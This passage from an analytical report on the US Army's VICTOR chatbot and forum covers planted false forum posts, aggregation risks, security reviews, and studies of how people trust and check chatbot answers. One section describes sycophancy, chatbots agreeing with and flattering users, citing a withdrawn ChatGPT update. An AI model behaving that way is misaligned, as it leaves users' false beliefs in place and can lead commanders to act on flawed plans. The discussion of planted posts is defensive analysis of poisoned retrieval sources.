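This matters for VICTOR because of its forum. A foreign intelligence service would have to get a false statement past writers and reviewers to plant it in a field manual, but might need only a soldier's stolen account, or a soldier willing to help, to plant it in the forum. Most false posts will probably be honest mistakes, but the chatbot would treat them the same way as planted ones.

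If an approved manual covers the subject, the system can rank the manual above a forum post and show the soldier both. False posts are a greater risk on new subjects, such as a drone that appeared at the front last month, because there may be no manual and few other posts to contradict them. The Army also most wants soldiers to share what they know about these new subjects.

The Army could have VICTOR repeat a claim from the forum only after a second unit had confirmed it. That would block many false posts but also hold back a true warning from the first unit to meet a new threat. It might be better to show the warning at once, marked as one unit's unconfirmed report, and have a moderator review it the same day. Moderators would also need a way to find answers or summaries that used a post they later removed.

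### When harmless items combine

Harmless pieces of information can become sensitive when combined. In 2018, journalists and researchers noticed that a public map made by the fitness app Strava showed the outlines of military bases. Each jogging route revealed very little, but in remote places the combined routes of many soldiers traced the perimeter. Executive Order 13526, from 2009, lets the US government classify a collection of unclassified items if the collection reveals something that the separate items don't.

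VICTOR could easily create such combinations. For example, one company might post about fitting cold-weather kits to its trucks, another might ask about loading the same trucks onto ships, and a third might seek advice on working with Norwegian forces. Each post is a normal use of the forum, but if all three companies belong to one brigade, the posts together suggest where it is going and roughly when. An enemy analyst might need weeks to find them across separate websites, while a chatbot that searches everything could connect them in one answer.

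Filtering by access rights wouldn't stop this, because the user may have permission to see every item. The Army could limit questions about particular units or remove unit names from posts and reports, though removing the names would make the advice harder to judge.

### Security reviews of the Army's command system

The Army has published no security review of VICTOR. The nearest comparison is Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a much larger platform that also brings together data from previously separate systems. Axios reports that it combines more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors.

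Reuters reported in October 2025 that an internal Army memo from September had called an early version of NGC2 "very high risk". According to the memo, any authorized user could reach all applications and data, regardless of clearance, and the Army couldn't see what users were doing. Some outside companies' applications had not gone through an Army security assessment, and one had 25 serious flaws in its code. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, replied that the memo was part of a process that had helped the Army find and fix such problems.

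Army officials told Axios in the summer of 2026 that every application now goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before soldiers use it. Army Cyber Command had tested the system's defenses over the previous year. During a recent exercise, monitoring software detected an application behaving strangely and automatically isolated it. On July 29 the Army announced that NGC2 was ready to expand across the force, although the general whose division tested it called it "functional but not optimized" (U.S. Army, *Army leaders*, 2026).

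These accounts partly support Garciga's reply, because the Army does seem to have acted on the memo's concerns about outside applications. But they come from the people responsible for the system and describe checks without giving the results. They also don't cover whether NGC2 now limits each user to the data they need, which was the most serious complaint in the memo.

VICTOR should be easier to secure, since it has one main vendor and doesn't direct weapons. But the complaints about access and record-keeping apply to any system that combines separate sources of information. The Army would have to make sure that loading some 1,600 databases into one platform didn't give every user access to all of them, and it would need records of who searched for what. Code scans wouldn't protect VICTOR from a false forum post, because the post is ordinary text and the software would be working as designed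 when retrieving it.

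## What trials with users and the use of military chatbots show

A wrong answer from VICTOR does little harm if the soldier checks the manual before acting, so whether soldiers check its answers matters about as much as its error rate. The Army hasn't published a trial of VICTOR with users. The closest evidence comes from experiments with other people and systems, and from the chatbots that military staff already use.

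### Changing an answer on a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they reject machine advice that is better than their own judgment.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the wings and tail of a partly hidden aircraft whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received a recommendation labelled as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

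People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the higher rate in the middle group to overconfidence in AI among people who know a little about it.

However, changing an answer isn't always a mistake. Participants averaged 2.65 out of 5 in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to take advice. This makes the experiment weaker evidence of who relies on AI too much than of who listens to it.

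The task also differs from using VICTOR. Participants had already committed to an answer, while a soldier who asks VICTOR a question often doesn't have one and may accept the first one offered. But the soldier will usually have more than ten seconds and be able to check the answer in a cited manual.

### The Air Force's planning trials

In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH, in which companies' AI tools and military staff worked on the same planning problems. In the second experiment, DASH 2, they chose ways to strike a set of targets. According to a Department of War account, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy "on par with human performance". Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* reports a general's statement that the tools were about 400 times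 faster, but that not all their plans would have worked. The official account also mentions a case in which only 70% of the recommendations were valid, and says a single adjustment would have raised that figure above 90%.

DASH 3 took place in Las Vegas in September 2025. It involved staff from the US, Canada and the UK, and tools from six companies and an Air Force team. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the humans' plans. The AI tools took less than a minute and the humans about 19 minutes.

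The gap is large, but it is between the best of several tools and typical human performance. Col. John Ohlund, who led the work, gave other caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organizers deliberately put the staff under stress and gave them unfamiliar problems. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and reworked the written briefing so its software could read them. Ohlund did not consider any of the companies' tools ready for operational use.

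DASH is only indirect evidence about VICTOR. It tested the quality of plans, and neither account of DASH 3 reports how often staff accepted a bad plan from a machine. One finding does favor VICTOR, since humans forgot or misremembered the briefing under pressure and the best tools did not make these errors. But that briefing was only about 20 pages long and people had prepared it carefully for the winning tool, while VICTOR's staff have some 1,600 databases to prepare.

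### Whether people open the sources

Citations are the main safeguard that Army officials have described for VICTOR, but they work only if soldiers open them. People rarely open cited sources in everyday searches. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which used a month of browsing data from 900 Americans, found that they clicked a cited source in about 1% of their visits to Google's AI summaries.

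Many of those searches probably didn't matter much. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students had more reason to check the references, because their task was to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. They still mostly ignored them. ChatGPT's references had the highest click rate, about 12%, though twelve students are too few to give a reliable rate. The students rated their satisfaction with most of the chatbots above 4 out of 5, including at least one whose references were often inaccurate.

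In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered three of them wrongly. Participants could also search the web, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Of the participants, 82 consulted a non-AI website for all six questions and 63 never consulted one. People who trusted chatbots were less likely to check.

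Whether the chatbot was right or wrong had no measurable effect on whether participants checked its answers. This is a problem for any system that relies on users to catch its mistakes, because a false answer can look like a true one. Participants who felt familiar with a topic were also more likely to accept a wrong answer about it. If this applies to soldiers, experience may protect them less than the Army might expect. However, feeling familiar with a trivia question is very different from having repaired trucks for ten years.

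Those who did check rarely used the links in the chatbot's answers, which led to only 1% of the non-AI pages they visited. They didn't need the links because they had a web search button beside the chatbot. For a soldier using VICTOR, the citation may be the quickest way to check, so it might be opened more often. The stakes were also low, since participants earned only £0.10 a question. A soldier setting up a jammer before an operation has a much better reason to check, but perhaps less time.

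People seem to be more careful when more is at stake. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with various labels describing the sources or the chatbot's confidence. People were more skeptical of the medical answers whatever the label. The labels had only small effects on how accurate people thought an answer was, and these disappeared once people learned whether it was correct.

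Confidence labels can also mislead. One person whom Warren and colleagues interviewed took "high confidence" to mean that the chatbot had already checked its answer and that she didn't need to. If VICTOR displayed a confidence label, some soldiers might treat it as a reason not to open the manual.

### Answers that agree with the user

Paul Scharre, a military AI specialist at the Center for a New American Security, raised another concern with WIRED, that AI models flatter their users by agreeing with them, which researchers call sycophancy. In an army, this could be worse than an ordinary error, because a commander's staff may already hesitate to contradict him, and they may hesitate even more if VictorBot has answered that his plan follows doctrine.

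The tendency exists in commercial chatbots. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update after acknowledging that the update had made the chatbot overly agreeable. It is less clear how much the tendency affects people's decisions.

Yazan and colleagues gave about half of their participants a neutral chatbot and the rest a warm one that gave the same answers with emojis and openings such as "Amazing question!" When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a participant would agree with it were about twice as high with the warm version, though the true increase could be anywhere from slight to nearly fourfold. The warm version didn't significantly reduce the number of questions people got right.

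The warm chatbot praised the question but didn't change its answer to suit the person asking, so the experiment tested friendliness more than agreement. The result supports part of Scharre's worry, because it suggests that a pleasant manner can make people accept mistakes. A plain, unemotional style would be an easy precaution for VICTOR.

When Das and colleagues' legal research systems gave wrong answers to questions with a false assumption, the situation was closer to that of the commander with a plan. The cause may have been sycophancy, or the models may have failed to detect the mistake. Either way, the answer leaves the user's false belief in place.

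Retrieval could help with simple questions. If a soldier asks, "Half an hour is enough for the engine heater, isn't it?" and the manual says an hour, the model has a passage that contradicts him. (The times are again invented.) Questions of judgment are harder. An officer who asks why small groups survive drones better than large ones assumes that they do, and a search for similar text will tend to find forum posts by people who agree. The model could summarize those posts accurately and still give a one-sided answer. VICTOR could reduce this problem by also searching for the opposite claim.

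### What better sources and training can do

Some of the evidence on citations is encouraging. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), clickable sources made people rely more on a chatbot's correct answers and less on its wrong ones. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and wrong answers, except that when an explanation contradicted itself, some people took it as a sign that something was wrong.

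This is compatible with the low click rates, because a source can help those who open it even if most people don't. Warren and colleagues note in their review of earlier research that checking sources helped people judge when to rely on an answer, although it didn't eliminate over-reliance. They also cite work suggesting that people engage more with evidence when they can expand it within the answer instead of following a link to another page. VICTOR is well suited to this because the relevant passage for a question about one setting may be only a sentence or two. The app could print it under the answer with the manual's title and date, which would save the soldier a click and be especially useful on a phone.

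Training is the other possible remedy, and the best evidence about it comes from West Point. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets. They compared the results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier international survey. When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, members of the public switched to the wrong answer about 18% of the time and cadets about 8%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores. (The paper also gives lower figures, 9.0% and 3.9%, which are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.)

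Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers said their adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested as when they said it was still in testing. The description made almost no difference to how often members of the public changed theirs. If soldiers respond like the cadets, publishing VICTOR's test results within the Army could help them decide how far to trust it.

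Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which would mean that cadets were as prone to algorithm aversion as the public. That figure is doubtful because the researchers seem to have included rounds in which a person was already right, agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. They counted 1,592 rounds for the 702 members of the public, close to the 1,580 or so easier rounds with AI advice that this group should have had in total.

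Training may not explain the cadets' advantage. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets three years later, when many more people had used chatbots. The cadets were volunteers, and they were better at recognizing the aircraft, getting 77% correct in practice compared with the public's 52%. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and background in AI, but the cadets were not randomly assigned to training. In the same analysis, people with a stronger background in AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice, which counts against the idea that teaching soldiers about AI is enough. Something else about the cadets, such as their military training or motivation, may have mattered more.

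In the original survey, people who knew a little about AI changed their answers most often. A one-hour class might bring soldiers who know nothing about AI to that level, which is another reason for caution. Soldiers might benefit more from practicing on VICTOR itself, with some questions that it gets wrong, so that they learn what its mistakes look like. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating their experiment with noncommissioned officers, which would bring it much closer to VICTOR's intended users, who include squad leaders.

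### Chatbots the military already uses

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, is by far the largest of the existing tools. It grew from 80,000 users at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*) and almost 1.7 million by early July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In September, more than 2 million people used it in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). That is around two thirds of the about 3 million people who have access to it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*).

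Most of the reported benefits concern office work. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes a team using GenAI.mil to streamline workflows for units such as the 82nd Airborne Division. Pentagon officials have also spoken proudly of using it to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). Someone can check a draft report before it is sent, but an answer that a mechanic reads on a phone beside a truck may not be checked at all.

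OpenAI's military chatbot, ChatGPT Mil, joined Google's Gemini on the platform on August 31, 2026, the same day as a version of Grok. According to Oliverio, an official advised that Gemini was useful for searching and ChatGPT for working with text. The user counts above cover the whole platform, so they don't show how many people have chosen ChatGPT Mil.

CamoGPT, the Army's own earlier chatbot, had 75,000 users in August 2025, according to the Army. Some of them may have since moved to GenAI.mil, which opened later. The Army reported that a team of eight ran CamoGPT using freely available models from Meta, Google and Mistral. It could handle classified data on the military's secret network, which would be an advantage over any system limited to unclassified material. One of CamoGPT's engineers expected a model trained for the Army to be much better at recognizing acronyms and basing its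 recommendations on doctrine.

AI-Assisted Maintenance (AIAM), the tool most like VICTOR, is also the smallest. It helps soldiers find and fix faults in equipment, and had 1,600 regular users in May 2026, according to the Army article *AIAM well underway with capabilities on full display* (Chmielewski, 2026). After soldiers of the 4th Infantry Division tested it, the developers changed its workflows to match how units do maintenance. The article claims that soldiers can get answers in seconds to problems that used to require studying a technical manual, and that the tool shortens diagnosis and frees experts to work on harder faults. These benefits are plausible, but the article was written to promote the tool and gives no measurements. In an October interview that appears to be about AIAM, Army official Nicholaus Saacks still described the benefit as an aim, saying the Army was "trying to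 take some of that cognitive and administrative burden off the soldiers" (*This AI tool could transform Army maintenance*, Federal News Network, 2026).

### Why user counts say little about accuracy

User counts are hard to interpret even as a measure of use. The headline of Constantin's article refers to 1.5 million "users", but its summary refers to 1.5 million "daily users", which would mean far heavier use. A person who tried GenAI.mil once because a supervisor suggested it may count the same as someone who depends on it. Senior officials have encouraged staff to use the platform, so some of the growth probably reflects that encouragement.

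Repeat use is better evidence that a tool is useful, because people tend to abandon tools that waste their time. GenAI.mil had about half a million "power users" in September (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*), which suggests that many people find it worthwhile. AIAM's 1,600 regular users may likewise be a better sign than a much larger number of people who had only opened it.

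People can keep using a tool that gives wrong answers if they don't notice the mistakes. The students in Ouyang and Narechania's study were happy with answers they had barely checked, and Yazan and colleagues' participants were no more likely to check the wrong answers than the right ones. Soldiers might discover a false answer about a radio setting within minutes, when the radio doesn't work, but they might not discover one about how an enemy unit uses drones until a battle, if at all.

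It is even harder to show that a chatbot improves decisions, because a soldier can ignore a correct answer, or use a wrong one in a plan that succeeds for other reasons. Maintenance is an unusually good area for measuring this. The Army could compare units with and without AIAM on repair time, the number of good parts mechanics replaced by mistake and how often the same fault returned. A comparison like this, run by someone outside the development team, would be more informative than further growth in the number of users.

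### What VICTOR would add

So many tools are already available that the Army needs a good reason to build another. Lt. Col. Nielsen's reason is that VICTOR would be one of the few sources with access to authoritative Army information. But Lauren Kahn, a researcher at the Georgetown center CSET who co-wrote both aircraft studies, told WIRED that she thinks large AI companies have the advantage in building such systems.

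Nielsen's claim is weak for doctrine, since other AI tools also draw on Army manuals. A soldier who has the right manual could probably get help with it from one of GenAI.mil's models. VICTOR is more useful when a soldier doesn't know which document to open or needs material that is hard to get elsewhere, such as after action reviews, observations from training centers and other soldiers' posts.

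Much of the available evidence supports Kahn. In the tests described earlier, models fine-tuned on military material didn't reliably beat the best general ones. CamoGPT's eight-person team didn't train its own models and used ones that large companies had released. Within nine months of its launch, GenAI.mil offered users models from three major suppliers. Those companies can spread the cost of improving their models over hundreds of millions of customers, which the Army would struggle to match for one app.

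The two views are compatible, though, because Nielsen was talking about information and Kahn about building the software. The Army could collect the reports, label them, remove the outdated ones and decide who may see them, which outsiders can't do. A commercial model could write the answers. VICTOR may already work somewhat like this, since Miller described an outside company running and fine-tuning the models. If so, Kahn's argument is mainly a reason not to spend much on training a special model.

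It also raises the question of whether VICTOR needs its own chatbot. The Army could instead connect VICTOR's collection to GenAI.mil, which most military staff can already access and many use regularly. Soldiers wouldn't have to learn another app, and they would get better models as the Pentagon added them. The Pentagon has also approved ChatGPT Mil for controlled unclassified information, which may cover a large part of what VICTOR holds.

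The main argument for a separate system is that it gives the Army control. The Army can decide that an approved manual outranks a forum post, show each passage's date and status, and adapt answers to a soldier's location. A general chatbot might not apply those rules reliably. The Army could also keep working if a supplier withdrew or restricted its model. CSET lists an article, with comments from Kahn, about a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense over military uses of AI, so the risk is real. But VICTOR also depends on a contractor, and the Army would be protected only if its contract let it keep the data and change the model.

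The forum is the strongest reason for a separate platform, because GenAI.mil's chatbots can't supply experience that a sergeant has never written down. It is also the part most likely to fail without constant attention, as the Army's earlier forums showed. Soldiers who can get quick answers from the chatbot may have less reason to visit the forum and answer each other's questions, and VICTOR would then gradually lose its supply of new material. The app could counter this by inviting soldiers to report back after trying an answer, and by sending questions it can't answer to people who might know.
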